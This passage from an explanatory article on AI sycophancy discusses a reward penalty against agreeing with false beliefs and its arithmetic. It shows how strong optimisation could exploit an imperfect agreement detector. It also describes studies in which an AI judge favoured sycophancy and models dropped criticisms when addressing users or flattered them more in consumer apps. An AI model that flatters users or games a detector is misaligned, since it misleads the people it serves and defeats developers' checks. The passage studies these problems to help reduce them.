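λ = (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀)

where M₁ is the average of e^(β × score) among the base policy's agreeing answers and M₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. If M₁ is smaller than M₀, no penalty is needed and λ is zero. They prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, this one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

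In the 60:40 example, M₁/M₀ is 1.5^β, so the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × β × log 1.5 = log 1.5 ≈ 0.405

This penalty exactly cancels the gap between the scores. The chatbot therefore still agrees with the false belief 30 per cent of the time, as often as the base policy did, however strong the optimisation is. Reducing that rate would take a larger penalty, such as 0.6, which would bring it down to 14 per cent at β = 5.

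The proof assumes a perfect detector of agreement. If the detector instead missed a fifth of the agreeing answers, perhaps because they endorse the belief only by implication, those answers would avoid the penalty and keep their advantage, so training would shift towards them. With λ at 0.405, agreement would reach 50 per cent at β = 5 and 84 per cent at β = 10, and most of it would be in answers the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit a detector's systematic errors, and this calculation suggests that even a fairly good detector could fail when optimisation is strong.

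The system must also detect that the user's belief is false, because a penalty on all agreement would penalize correct answers, such as confirming that Paris is the capital of France. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that an answer is sycophantic only if it moves towards something the user has expressed and becomes less accurate, less critical or less complete as a result. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires a judgment that a simple detector cannot make, and they have tried it on only 48 examples.

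*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) describes a way to collect training data for sycophancy detectors without deciding what is true. The researchers ask a model 30 times whether something is good or bad and record its usual verdict. In a new conversation, a user states the opposite preference and asks again. If the verdict changes, the user's preference must have changed it. The researchers also forbid the model to mention the preference at the start of its answer, so that a detector can't rely on phrases such as "your preference is valid". This method detects only changes in a model's verdict, so it misses a model whose usual verdict is already too lenient.

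Shapira and colleagues studied the penalty only in theory. For practical evidence, they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who detected agreement from a model's internal activity and subtracted it from the reward, which reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. That makes a penalty one of the better-supported remedies. It is less clear how much the penalty reduces helpfulness, and this is harder to determine because a chatbot can easily avoid agreeing by being contrary.

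### Can AI feedback avoid the bias?

If the bias comes from human raters, developers could replace them with an AI system that judges answers by written rules. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach. But the AI judge may have the same bias, because it learned from human writing and often from human preferences.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) found that written rules against sycophancy did not stop a model from favouring it. The researchers had Gemma, Google's family of open models, compare answers using Claude's constitution, an Anthropic document that explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. Sycophancy received a positive weight, which means it counted in an answer's favour.

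A reward built from named behaviours is at least easy to inspect and change. When the researchers penalised sycophancy more heavily, the ratings depended much less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike the same content. They also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not receive a positive weight. Both methods work only for biases that someone has thought to include among the named behaviours.

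How developers present the question to an AI judge may also matter. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, showed seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. They first asked each model to evaluate the unnamed narrator, then gave it the same post as a message from the user. When replying to the user, the models left out between 28 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46 per cent (Llama 3.3) of the criticisms they had made of the narrator. Changes in the other direction were much rarer. Most models left out even more when the context indicated that the user was lonely or distressed.

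Some of this difference arises because the researchers asked for an evaluation in the first case and only presented the post in the second. A franker verdict is also not always more accurate. Different models blamed the narrator in between 58 and 94 per cent of the posts, so some of their verdicts must be wrong. Still, the result suggests a simple precaution, which is to have an AI judge assess answers as a third party rather than as the user's conversation partner. The researchers did not test whether labels collected this way would train a less sycophantic chatbot.

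Developers should also test any remedy in the product that people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek responded to the same prompts in the companies' consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. The apps were generally more sycophantic, but DeepSeek showed the reverse on one measure. It told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault in 82 per cent of cases through the programming interface and 43 per cent in the app. The apps add their own instructions and other features to the model, so a chatbot could still flatter its users even after training has removed the bias from the model.
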